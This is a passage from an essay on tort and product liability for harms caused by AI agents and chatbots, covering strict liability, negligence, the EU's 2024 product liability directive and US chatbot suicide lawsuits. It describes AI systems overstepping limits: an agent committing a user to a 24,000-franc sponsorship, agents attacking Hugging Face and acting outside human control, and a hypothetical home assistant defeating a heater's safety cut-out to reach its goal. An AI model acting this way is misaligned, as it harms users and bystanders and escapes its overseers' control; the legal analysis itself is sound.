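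Some lawyers prefer the comparison with wild animals, because a tiger, like an agent, acts for itself. Under section 22, the keeper of a wild animal is liable for the physical harm it causes, however carefully it was confined. The victim does not have to prove that the particular animal was dangerous, because the rule covers the whole category of animals that have not been generally domesticated and are likely to injure someone unless restrained. Owners of dogs and other ordinary animals are strictly liable only if they know, or have reason to know, that their animal is abnormally dangerous. A court that extended these rules to software would have to decide whether a language model is more like a tiger or a dog. If the court treated it like a dog, the owner would have some reason not to find out how it behaves.

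American law has a limit similar to the one in *Cambridge Water*. Strict liability covers only harm that comes from the risk that made the activity dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened the mink on a nearby farm into killing their young. The Supreme Court of Washington held that the blasting company was not strictly liable, because people regard blasting as dangerous due to flying debris and shock waves, not because it might frighten mink.

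### Stretching negligence instead

Many scholars think ordinary negligence law can cover most harm from unforeseen AI behaviour if judges interpret foreseeability broadly. Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that a developer can be negligent as long as the category of harm was foreseeable, and that AI requires targeted refinements to the law rather than an overhaul. Gabriel Weil, who favours strict liability, takes a similar view of proximate cause, the test of how closely the carelessness is linked to the injury.

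Abungu would make the change earlier. A negligence claimant must first show that the defendant owed a duty of care, which the judge usually decides. Juries then decide whether the defendant was careless and whether the link to the injury was close enough. Abungu would leave the jury's questions alone. He worries about judges who dismiss a case at the start because nobody could have foreseen the particular accident. When deciding duty, Oregon courts in effect presume that the harm was foreseeable. Iowa and Nebraska courts presume a duty unless there are strong policy reasons against it. New York courts examine the facts of each case, and Abungu wants the most change there. He would have courts accept, as a general category of foreseeable harm, that autonomous agents may injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. His proposal covers personal injury only, so it would not help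 Hugging Face.

Abungu's first main argument is that courts sometimes shift the burden of proof to a defendant whose own conduct made the facts hard to prove, and that a developer of opaque models has done something similar. His second is about abstraction choices, and he supports it by naming alternatives that people can follow more easily, such as decision trees and shallow neural networks. He also says that courts have often found an industry's custom to be careless, in answer to the objection that the whole industry builds models this way.

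That answer is right about the law, but the choice he describes is less realistic than it sounds. A decision tree can't book a gym class from a plain-English request, and most of what agents do has no transparent alternative. The developer's real decision is therefore whether to build and run agents at all, and how many. Courts in negligence cases seldom judge that kind of decision. According to an essay in Noema, a developer is liable only if it skipped a well-established precaution that the victim can prove would have prevented the injury. A company that did all the standard testing would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards would probably fail.

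A broad test of foreseeability also leaves open who should pay. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, discusses a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot at Davos. While he slept, it agreed on his behalf to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. Anyone could have foreseen that agents sometimes exceed their instructions, but that does not determine how the user and the developer should share the loss. Yao would have the court use the agent's log to find the step at which the agent departed from the task the user had authorised.

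### "The AI did it" in California and England

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, a rule that helps LASST in its suit against OpenAI. Air Canada had already tried a similar defence in Canada, after its chatbot promised customers a discount that did not exist. The company suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission" and rejected. No Californian court had ruled on the argument when the Assembly passed the bill by 70 votes to 1.

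The Act is narrower than it looks because it leaves other defences open. TechNet, an industry group, objected that the bill would create strict liability and remove arguments about foreseeability. In response, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) said that the bill did not change the basis of liability. The Senate then added a subsection that lets defendants raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and present evidence that someone else was partly at fault.

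The California State Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) gives the example of a company that skips safety tests on its navigation software. A car using the software meets an unmarked road closure, speeds up and hits a pedestrian. The company cannot blame the car's "decision" to accelerate, and the pedestrian wins by showing that the testing was poor. If the company had tested thoroughly and the failure was quite new, it could still plead that no reasonable developer would have expected such an accident. For unforeseen behaviour, that defence matters more than the one the Act bars, which is that the AI caused the harm by itself.

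England has reached much the same position without a statute. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group set up under the Master of the Rolls, a senior judge, published a legal statement on liability for AI harms on 7 July 2026, the day before OpenAI's agents began their main attack on Hugging Face. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the statement's conclusion that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for an AI's autonomous acts, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The phrase "of the kind" helps victims because only the type of act needs to have been foreseeable, not the exact act.

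The taskforce is less inclined to hold developers liable when a person misuses the system. It compares them to a knife maker, who knows that some buyers will stab people but is not usually liable for the stabbings. An AI developer might be liable if its system was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, or if it could and should have prevented the misuse. The facts would have to be more extreme for a system with a more general purpose.

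English law also lacks a rule that treats an AI agent as an employee. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports the taskforce's view that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI, because vicarious liability means answering for another legal person. Duties that a party cannot delegate, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely, are a partial exception. A hospital would probably be liable if an AI harmed a patient, even if the hospital had used the AI carefully. Most other people harmed by an AI get nothing if the defendant was careful. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting of the taskforce's statement, told the Law Gazette that people consulted about it had raised this gap. He noted that strict product liability does not cover pure software. The statement does not bind judges, though they will probably consult it.

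### Equal care, different amounts of activity

Another argument for strict liability concerns incentives rather than compensation. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that negligence and strict liability can make a company equally careful, but only strict liability makes it consider how much of the activity to carry on.

Suppose a laboratory is deciding how many large tests of its hacking agents to run each month. The figures here are invented and in thousands of dollars. Supervising a test properly costs 3 and cuts the expected harm to strangers from 10 to 4. Because supervision costs less than the harm it prevents, a court would call an unsupervised test negligent. The laboratory will supervise its tests under either rule. In negligence, spending 3 avoids expected liability of 10. Under strict liability, supervision lowers the laboratory's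 total cost per test from 10 to 7, made up of 3 for supervision and 4 in expected damages. Each further test teaches the laboratory less, so the first is worth 15 to it and the next four are worth 10, 6, 4 and 2.

| Tests a month | Total value | Cost of care | Expected harm | Profit under negligence | Profit under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 2 | 25 | 6 | 8 | 19 | 11 |
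| 3 | 31 | 9 | 12 | 22 | 10 |
| 4 | 35 | 12 | 16 | 23 | 7 |
| 5 | 37 | 15 | 20 | 22 | 2 |

A careful laboratory runs four tests under negligence, because it pays for none of the remaining harm, but only two under strict liability. Once the harm to strangers is counted, two tests produce a net benefit of 11, and four produce only 7. The laboratory ran too many tests, even though it was careful in each one. In theory a court could call the third test negligent, but it would have to know what each test was worth, and judges rarely try to work that out. The problem is especially serious for agents because they are so cheap to copy that a company can take reasonable care over each one and still run a million of them.

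Shavell's result is strongest when the victims are strangers who can do little to protect themselves, as here. Hugging Face could have done something, though, because a platform can secure its servers. A court can reduce a careless victim's damages, but strict liability still gives victims less reason to limit how much they expose to risk.

The table also shows that strict liability leads to fewer tests, as the industry fears. If each test also produced security knowledge worth 4 to the public that the laboratory could not charge for, the best number of tests would be four. Negligence would then produce the right amount of testing and strict liability too little. The usual economic remedy is to subsidise the useful research and still charge for the harm, but legislatures do not always provide the subsidy. Dickinson (2026) makes a broader version of the objection in *Law Proofing the Future*,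 arguing that laws written for a particular technology lock in early designs and protect the large companies that help draft them, and that the general common law is enough. This is a stronger argument against a special AI statute than against *Rylands*, which is itself general common law.

### Harm that no company could pay for

Shavell's comparison assumes that the defendant can pay for the harm. He called the failure of this assumption the judgment-proof problem. Imagine a company worth $20 billion whose model has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected liability is only $200 million a year. It would refuse to spend $500 million a year to remove the risk, even though that would prevent twice as much expected harm. Making several companies jointly liable increases the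 money available for damages, but not by nearly enough to cover the worst cases, and nobody could sue if the catastrophe destroyed the courts.

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is mainly an attempt to solve this problem. He argues that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. He would also add punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, when a company caused a smaller harm but risked an uninsurable one. In the example, the company could not pay $80 billion of the catastrophe's damages. At a 1% chance a year, that is an expected annual loss of $800 million for which it is not liable in practice. If the same weakness also causes about four smaller accidents a year, a court could add $200 million to the damages for each. The company would then face the full $1 billion, so it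 would save money by spending $500 million on the precaution.

Weil's idea is ingenious, but it faces several obstacles. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil would drop that requirement. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above single-digit multiples of the actual loss would be constitutional. If each small accident did $5 million of damage, Weil's addition would be 40 times that. Courts can take account of harm that a defendant's conduct might have caused, but somebody, perhaps a jury, would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. The method also works only if small accidents come before the large one and have the same causes. If a model caused no accidents before a disaster, courts would have no earlier case in which to charge for the risk.

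Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer could charge more for riskier models and insist on precautions, so the developer would face these costs before any accident. Insurance is not a substitute for stricter liability, as some people suggest, because a liability policy pays only what the policyholder legally owes. A developer that expects to win in court on foreseeability has little reason to buy much cover. Insurers also have few past losses on which to base premiums, and thousands of customers relying on the same model could suffer the same failure on the same day. No insurer is likely to promise $100 billion, so compulsory insurance would raise the limit on what victims can recover but not remove it.

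Strict liability does not itself forbid anything, so even if all this worked, a developer willing to pay damages could carry on as before. A court can order a defendant to stop a nuisance, but generally only once the harm has begun or is plainly about to. Rylands kept his reservoir after Fletcher won the case. When the legal historian A. W. B. Simpson inspected it before publishing an article about the case in 1984, it was still in use and still leaking, with a capacity of more than four million gallons.

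## Infected blood and the EU's new product rules: defects no one could have known

Under *Rylands v Fletcher*, a careful defendant still escapes liability if nobody could have foreseen that type of harm. Courts in New Jersey and England have gone further in some product liability cases, holding producers liable for dangers that the producers said no one could have detected. The European Union now has product rules that deal with AI directly.

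### Asbestos and grey teeth

In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), the claimants said that companies selling asbestos products should have warned of the danger to health. The companies raised the state-of-the-art defence, that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the danger. The New Jersey Supreme Court refused to allow the defence. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's digest, *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1983), the court treated the companies as knowing of the danger, regardless of what scientists knew at the time. The only issue left for trial was whether a warning would have made the products safer without making them less useful.

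The court's reasons, set out in the Third Circuit's *In Re Asbestos Litigation* (1987), were mostly practical. A company that pays for injuries can add the cost to its prices, so that its customers share the loss. It also has a reason to make its products safer. A trial is cheaper and less confusing if the jury does not have to work out what scientists could have discovered decades earlier. Although nobody can guard against a danger that nobody can discover, the safety argument still has some force, because what people can discover depends partly on how much research companies do, and a company that must pay for unknown dangers has a reason to look for them.

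The court in Beshada treated it as irrelevant whether the dangers of asbestos had been knowable, so the case did not establish that they were unknowable. The court later remarked that information available early on might have alerted the companies.

The same court drew back two years later in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984). Carol Ann Feldman had grey teeth because she had taken a tetracycline antibiotic as a small child in the early 1960s. She said the drug was Lederle's Declomycin. Lederle said it had not known of the side effect when it issued its literature for doctors. The court held that a drug company has to warn only of dangers it knew or should have known about, since a warning of an unknowable danger "warns one of nothing". The same criticism applies to a developer's notice that its model may behave unexpectedly.

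*Feldman* still helped claimants by requiring the company to prove that the information was not reasonably available, because a company knows its field better than a patient does. The court also defined available information broadly, to include preliminary research and complaints from doctors or customers. Lederle's letters undermined its defence for part of the period. In November 1962 it told the US Food and Drug Administration that it wanted to add a warning about discoloured teeth to all its tetracyclines, but it sold Declomycin without one until December 1963, partly because the agency saw too little evidence about that particular drug. The court ordered a new trial.

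The New Jersey Supreme Court later confined *Beshada* to its own circumstances, which in practice meant asbestos, but did not overrule it. Asbestos companies argued in federal court that New Jersey was discriminating against them. The Third Circuit upheld the rule, giving particular weight to the difficulty of managing so many cases, of which more than 30,000 had been filed across the country by 1986. The strictest American rule on unknowable dangers therefore survived largely as a way to manage an exceptional number of lawsuits, which makes it a weak precedent for AI.

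### A known risk in an unknown bag

A supplier may also know that a danger exists without being able to detect it. In 1975 the New Jersey court refused to apply strict liability to a charity that supplied blood carrying an undetectable hepatitis virus, mainly because it did not want to burden a service vital to public health. A judge in England's Queen's Bench Division reached the opposite result in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001).

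The 114 claimants caught hepatitis C from transfusions on or after 1 March 1988. They sued under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented in British law a 1985 European directive that makes producers strictly liable for defective products. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but for much of the period no test could identify the infected bags.

Under the Act a product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. The Authority argued that nobody was entitled to expect it to remove a risk it had no means of removing. CMS's *The Hepatitis C case* reports that Mr Justice Burton ruled it irrelevant that the risk was unavoidable. The infected bags differed from the ones the Authority meant to supply, and the public was entitled to expect clean blood.

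The Authority then raised the state-of-the-art defence, but Burton held that it covers only unknown risks. A producer that keeps supplying a product after learning of the risk is liable for every defective unit, even if it cannot tell which ones are defective. Mondaq's *Hepatitis C Judgment* (2001) put the compensation at more than £6 million.

A company that knows how often its agent takes forbidden shortcuts is in a similar position. On Burton's reasoning, being unable to tell which task will go wrong is no defence. The comparison is imperfect because an infected bag differed from the clean ones, whereas every copy of a model contains the same numbers and so has the same tendency to misbehave. That tendency is more like a side effect of a drug made exactly as intended, and a court would have to decide how safe the public is entitled to expect the design to be. Later English judges have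 also been less strict than Burton. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a case about a broken hip implant, the High Court accepted that it can sometimes matter whether a risk was avoidable.

### Whose knowledge counts

The European Commission thought that the British Act let a company rely on its own ignorance, or on that of its competitors, which would make the state-of-the-art defence very generous. Under the Act, the defence depends on whether "a producer of products of the same description" might be expected to have discovered the defect. The Commission argued that this wording turned strict liability into liability for negligence, because a company that took its industry's standard precautions could escape.

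In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice dismissed the complaint because no British court had read the Act that way, but it also explained the defence. The test is the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge at the time, in any industry, and the law presumes that the producer has it. Low standards across an industry and a company's failure to read the research are therefore no excuse.

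The Court added that the knowledge must have been accessible. Its adviser in the case, Advocate General Tesauro, gave the example of a study published in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal, which a European producer could hardly be expected to find. But Izquierdo Grau (2024), in *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*, points out that machine translation and AI now make it difficult to plead ignorance of published science.

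Unpublished science is a harder problem for AI, because a few companies hold much of the knowledge about how the most capable models fail. A small developer probably has no access to a rival's private test results, so it could still use the defence. But a company whose own tests had revealed the defect could hardly argue that nobody could have discovered it.

### What the new directive covers

The 1985 directive did not mention software. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)495* (2022) also found that injured people struggled to prove their claims in complex cases, such as those involving AI-enabled products. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), Directive (EU) 2024/2853, replaces the old rules for products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The published text had said "after 9 December", which left a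 one-day gap between the old and new rules. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed the gap in May.

Article 4 includes software in the definition of a product. According to the preamble, this covers AI systems whether they run on a device or in the cloud, and an AI developer counts as a manufacturer. Information, such as the content of an e-book, is not a product. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

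Suppose a company sells a home assistant in June 2027 to Marta, who lives in an EU country. The assistant runs on a small speaker, controls the heating and the smart plugs, and learns from the household's reactions. Its goal is to keep each room at the temperature people ask for. In December an electric heater in the living room starts to overheat, and its safety cut-out keeps switching it off. The assistant learns that turning the plug off and on resets the cut-out, so the room warms up and the complaints stop. One night it does this eleven times, the curtains catch fire and Marta burns her hand. Nobody at the company wanted or predicted this habit, which the assistant developed after the sale.

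### Proving the defect

Marta has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that the company was careless. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court has to consider all the circumstances, including any ability the product has to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. It also has to consider how other connected products, such as the heater, might foreseeably affect the assistant.

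In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council almost named emergent behaviour, saying they wanted a company to be liable for harm when it has built something that can "develop unexpected behaviour". On this view, the company is responsible because it chose to build a product that could behave in ways it did not expect. A warning in the manual would not help the company much, because under the preamble it cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect.

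But Marta can win only if the assistant was defective, and the fire alone doesn't establish that. UK Human Rights Blog describes European product law as "qualified strict liability", because the test for a defect raises some of the same questions as negligence. The company might argue that people know learning devices make mistakes. That argument is weak when the device has defeated a fire precaution, though it would be stronger if the assistant had only misjudged the weather and left her cold. Izquierdo Grau thinks the public expects AI products to be particularly safe because they can endanger life. Some scholars would rather ask whether a safer design was available at a reasonable cost, a question familiar from American design cases.

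Marta cannot explain how the assistant learned its habit, and Articles 9 and 10 are meant to help claimants like her. Once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the assistant's logs and the company's test results. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the material in a form she can understand.

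If the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the assistant was defective. It also presumes a defect if Marta shows that:

- the assistant broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use.

A company that leaves out legally required logging can trigger the first of these presumptions. A resetting plug that starts a fire may well be an obvious malfunction.

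Article 10 has a further rule for technically complex cases, which Marta can use if the earlier ones aren't enough. If proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, she only has to show that the assistant was *likely* to be defective, or that the defect was a likely cause of the fire. She can establish that difficulty without explaining how the system works internally. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, and she still needs some evidence. A record of eleven resets in one night would probably be enough, but a victim whose device left no trace would have a much harder time.

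### A defect that appears after the sale

The company would naturally argue that the assistant was safe in June. Article 11 excuses a manufacturer that can show the defect probably arose after it placed the product on the market, but not if the defect is due to software, or to a missing safety update, within the manufacturer's control. Control lasts for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, itself or through another company, and the preamble mentions machine-learning algorithms. Because Marta's assistant still receives updates, the company cannot rely on the six-month delay.

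If the company had sent out a correction in November and Marta had negligently failed to install it, a court could reduce her compensation or refuse it. The company would also have a better argument if it could no longer update the assistant, because it would say that the dangerous habit arose after its control ended. Marta would answer that the defect was the assistant's ability to learn such habits without limit, which it had on the day she bought it.

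A manufacturer can even remain liable for longer because its AI system has changed through learning in a way the company did not foresee. A victim normally loses the right to compensation ten years after the manufacturer places the product on the market, or after 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, and according to the preamble, an AI system's continuous learning can amount to one. Where safety law sets no other threshold, a change counts as substantial only if it increases or alters the danger and the manufacturer did not foresee it in the initial risk assessment.

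### Where the state-of-the-art defence might work

The company's best remaining argument is the state-of-the-art defence. Under Article 11, the company must prove that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The preamble adopts the standard from *Commission v United Kingdom*, so the company's own knowledge does not decide the matter.

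Much depends on how the defect is described, as with foreseeability in negligence. The company will say it was a habit the system learned in one living room from one family's complaints, which no laboratory could have found. Marta will describe it as a learning system with nothing to stop it from overriding safety devices. Engineers already knew that such systems reach their goals through loopholes, and a test with an overheating heater would have been easy to run. *A v National Blood Authority* supports her, because the Blood Authority lost even though it could not tell which bags were infected. Izquierdo Grau similarly argues that unpredictability is an implicit risk of every product containing AI, so a manufacturer cannot treat it as an unknown risk.

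He also argues that a product's data and experience limit how unpredictable its decisions can be. The break-in at Hugging Face makes this argument less convincing. Not everyone expects the defence to be so weak. He quotes two scholars of automated vehicles, Chatzipanagiotis and Leloudas, who expect it to play a key role for those vehicles despite its very high requirements.

A good objection to describing the defect as broadly as possible is that no AI developer could then ever use the defence, because everyone knows that AI can behave unexpectedly. Yet the Parliament and Council kept the defence for software as well as for other products. The preamble's sentence about unexpected behaviour supports liability, but a preamble only guides the interpretation of the articles and cannot override them. A court will probably look for knowledge of something more specific than "AI is unpredictable"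 and less specific than "this assistant will reset this plug". Marta's case falls well within that range.

The outcome might be different if the assistant had instead learned to play a faint tone that made the heater ignore its thermostat, through an interaction between two devices that no engineer had ever described. Nobody would have known what to test for, so the company could argue quite strongly that even the most advanced knowledge would not have revealed the defect. It would still have to prove this across every branch of science and technology, and Marta could ask to see its test records.

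The date at which the court measures knowledge could also decide the case. Article 11 refers to the time when the manufacturer placed the product on the market "or" the period during which it controlled the product. Suppose a university publishes a paper about the tone in October, two months before the fire. If the company may choose the earlier date, it has a defence, because nobody knew of the tone in June. If it must show that the defect was undiscoverable throughout its period of control, the defence fails because of the October paper. One passage of the preamble mentions only the period of control, while another repeats the "or". The stricter reading fits better with the other articles, which hold a manufacturer responsible for software for as long as the manufacturer can change it.

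### States that refuse the defence

Marta's chances in this second case also depend on where she lives, because European governments have never agreed about the defence. Izquierdo Grau traces their dispute to thalidomide, a drug that pregnant women took for nausea and that caused malformations in about 4,000 babies in Germany. A draft directive of 1976 would have made manufacturers liable even for defects that nobody could detect. In 1979 the European Parliament proposed exempting manufacturers from liability for such defects. As a compromise, the 1985 directive provided the defence but let each state exclude it. Finland and Luxembourg excluded it for all products, Spain for medicines and food, and France and Germany for certain medical products.

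Article 18 of the new directive lets states keep existing exclusions of the defence if they notify the Commission. A state can also introduce a new exclusion, but only for specific categories of products, and it must show that the measure is proportionate and serves the public interest. It then has to wait up to six months for the Commission's non-binding opinion. A government could, for example, try to remove the defence for household robots or AI agents. Izquierdo Grau, writing about the draft directive, considered this option essential for AI but warned that it could leave people with different rights in different countries. He hoped that the Commission's opinions would keep national laws similar.

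All this assumes that Marta's parliament has turned the directive into national law. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline. In *Faccini Dori* (1994), the European Court of Justice confirmed that a person can't rely on a directive against a private company if it hasn't been made national law. If her country missed the deadline, its judges would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible. They might find it difficult to read an ability to send updates into a statute written for products without software.

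### Losses and victims left out

Even if Marta wins, she will not recover everything the fire cost her.

| Loss | Compensation under the directive |
|---|---|
| Burned hand, medical bills and lost wages | Yes |
| Trauma | Yes, if it is medically recognised |
| Marta's curtains and a neighbour's scorched wall | Yes |
| Family photographs on a ruined hard drive | Yes, unless she can restore them at no cost |
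| The assistant itself | No |
| A laptop used only for work | No |
| Work files on the family computer | No |

The neighbour can claim too, although he never bought the assistant. The company cannot use its terms of service to exclude or cap what it owes either of them. The new rules also drop the bar on claims for property damage below €500, which the European Commission had criticised.

Only natural persons can claim compensation under the directive, though an insurer that has paid a victim may be able to take over the claim. Hugging Face, as a company, could not have used the directive against OpenAI. The customer who lost a place in the gym queue could not have used it either, because it does not cover purely economic loss. It also does not cover privacy breaches or discrimination by themselves. Other national laws may cover such losses. The directive is therefore most useful for physical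 accidents at home, whereas the best-known incidents with AI agents have mostly involved other people's computers and data.

Like other liability rules, the directive forbids nothing, so the company can keep selling the assistant unless another law stops it. If a regulator orders a recall, a court will consider the recall when deciding whether the product was defective, but the order alone does not create a presumption that it was.

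The Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who sued under ordinary national rules. It would have let judges order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. UK Human Rights Blog notes that the proposal covered more than harm to consumers, so it might have helped a company in Hugging Face's position. The proposal stalled, and the Commission withdrew it in 2025. It would have helped less with behaviour that nobody could have foreseen, because a claimant would still have had to show that somebody was at fault.

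### British law after Brexit

The United Kingdom left the EU before the new directive and still relies on its 1987 Act. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) reports that the taskforce, the expert group on English law, thinks the Act may cover an AI-enabled smart fridge but is unlikely to cover software on its own. If Marta lived in England, she could sue under the Act over an assistant built into a speaker, but a friend who used the same assistant as a phone app would probably have to prove negligence.

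Marta would be worse off in England even with the speaker. The Act gives a producer a defence if the defect did not exist when it supplied the product, and has no equivalent of the EU's rule on continuing control through updates. She would have to persuade the judge that the defect was the assistant's ability to learn dangerous habits, which it had from the start. The Law Commission, the official body that recommends changes to the law, is reviewing the Act. According to UK Human Rights Blog, it may consider both the exclusion of software and the EU's new rules.

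## Chatbot lawsuits in the United States: is unexpected behaviour a design defect?

European Union law defines software as a product. The United States has no such federal law, and its rules on defective products come mainly from state judges, who developed them for cars, tools and drugs. Since 2024, people who say a chatbot drove a relative to suicide have been asking courts to apply those rules to AI. They usually allege a design defect, which is a flaw shared by every copy of a product, rather than a manufacturing defect, such as a cracked bolt in one car. No company wanted its chatbot to encourage suicide, so the cases raise the question of whether behaviour that nobody intended can be part of a design.

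### Two tests for a bad design

Under the consumer expectations test, a product's design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. The company must have been able to foresee the use, but not necessarily the danger. A teenager who confides in a chatbot is using it in a foreseeable way, even if its designers intended it for homework. The EU's definition is similar but is based on what people are *entitled* to expect.

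The risk-utility test weighs a design's dangers against its benefits. The claimant usually has to name a reasonable alternative design, meaning a practical change that would have made the product safer without costing too much or spoiling it. The American Law Institute's 1998 *Restatement* on product liability requires this in most cases and counts only "foreseeable risks of harm". Under that version of the test, a danger that nobody could have foreseen does not make a design defective, however serious.

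Most of the chatbot cases are in California, where the rules favour claimants more. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the state's Supreme Court let claimants rely on either test. Once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. The jury may also use hindsight, so what the company could have known matters less. But in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the court reserved the consumer test for products that jurors can judge from everyday experience. OpenAI can argue that a language model is too complicated for that. Claimants can fairly reply that jurors don't need to understand a model to know how it should respond to a suicidal child.

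The consumer test may also become harder for claimants to meet as people read more about chatbots that flatter and mislead. If people come to expect this behaviour, a flattering chatbot is no less safe than they expected.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he killed himself in February 2024. For about ten months he had used Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional people, and he had become deeply attached to one based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google, which had employed the founders and later licensed the company's model.

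The defendants in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) asked the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case. They argued that the app was a service rather than a product, and that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred the claims. The court let most of the claims proceed, including those for product liability and negligence. Judge Anne Conway said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

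American courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products, so product law does not cover a violent video game that inspires a stabbing. But a Florida court treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product when a pedestrian blamed it for distracting the driver who hit him. Conway likewise treated the chatbot app as a product as far as Garcia's claims arose from its design. Garcia complained that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had characters that imitated human mannerisms such as stuttering. Conway wrote that the conversations may have done the harm, but that they "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

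On negligence, the judge applied a Florida rule that anyone whose activity creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk" must take care to reduce it. Garcia alleged that Google employees had warned years earlier that people might read too much meaning into a language model's words. The warning covered only the general risk, but that was enough at this stage.

Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling decided. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) presents it as extending to chatbots the design-based reasoning that courts had already applied to social media. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* treats whether a chatbot is a product as an open question. The order falls between these readings, because Conway called the app a product for some purposes but had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. The case had settled by the end of January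 2026, before the court reached the merits or a jury considered whether the design was defective. The ruling does not bind other judges.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases beside it

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025. That August, his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in them. Their claims include strict product liability, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that they rely on the consumer expectations test. They also allege that OpenAI had the technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

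Answering the suit, OpenAI blamed Adam's misuse of ChatGPT, including use it called unforeseeable, and said the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that OpenAI also describes ChatGPT in its filings as a software-based service. That argument largely failed in *Garcia*. The court may also have to decide whether ChatGPT's replies are protected by the First Amendment or by Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what other people post.

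The claim that the use was unforeseeable looks weak. In a post published weeks after Adam's death, OpenAI wrote that its safety tests already covered the models' answers to questions about suicide. A company that tests for such conversations expects some users to have them. OpenAI might still say that it did not foresee how the safeguards would perform over months of conversation, but that argument concerns the exact mechanism rather than the type of harm.

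The case has moved slowly. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the San Francisco Superior Court grouped it with eleven others to be managed together and paused them all until a new judge took over. OpenAI had supported this and the Raines had opposed it. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that the claimants' lawyers told the court in July that the number of suits could soon grow from about two dozen to 50 or more. By August, Judge Ethan Schulman was still approving the team of lawyers who would lead the claimants' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). No American jury appears to have decided yet whether a chatbot's design was defective.

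Some cases are proceeding separately. In April a federal judge refused to halt a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). In Florida, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Its foreseeability argument is stronger here than in *Raine*, because the harm depended on the gunman's decision to commit a crime.

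State governments have mostly avoided the question of defects. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states filed coordinated suits on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were not. To prove that, a state has to compare OpenAI's public statements with what its products did, but it does not have to show how OpenAI should have built the model. Iowa added a claim about the testing of autonomous agents.

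Claimants concerned about agents have taken a similar approach. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over incidents in which agents acted outside human control, including a false report to the Philadelphia police. American product law would have helped them little because, like the EU's, it mainly covers injury and property damage.

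### The update that agreed too much

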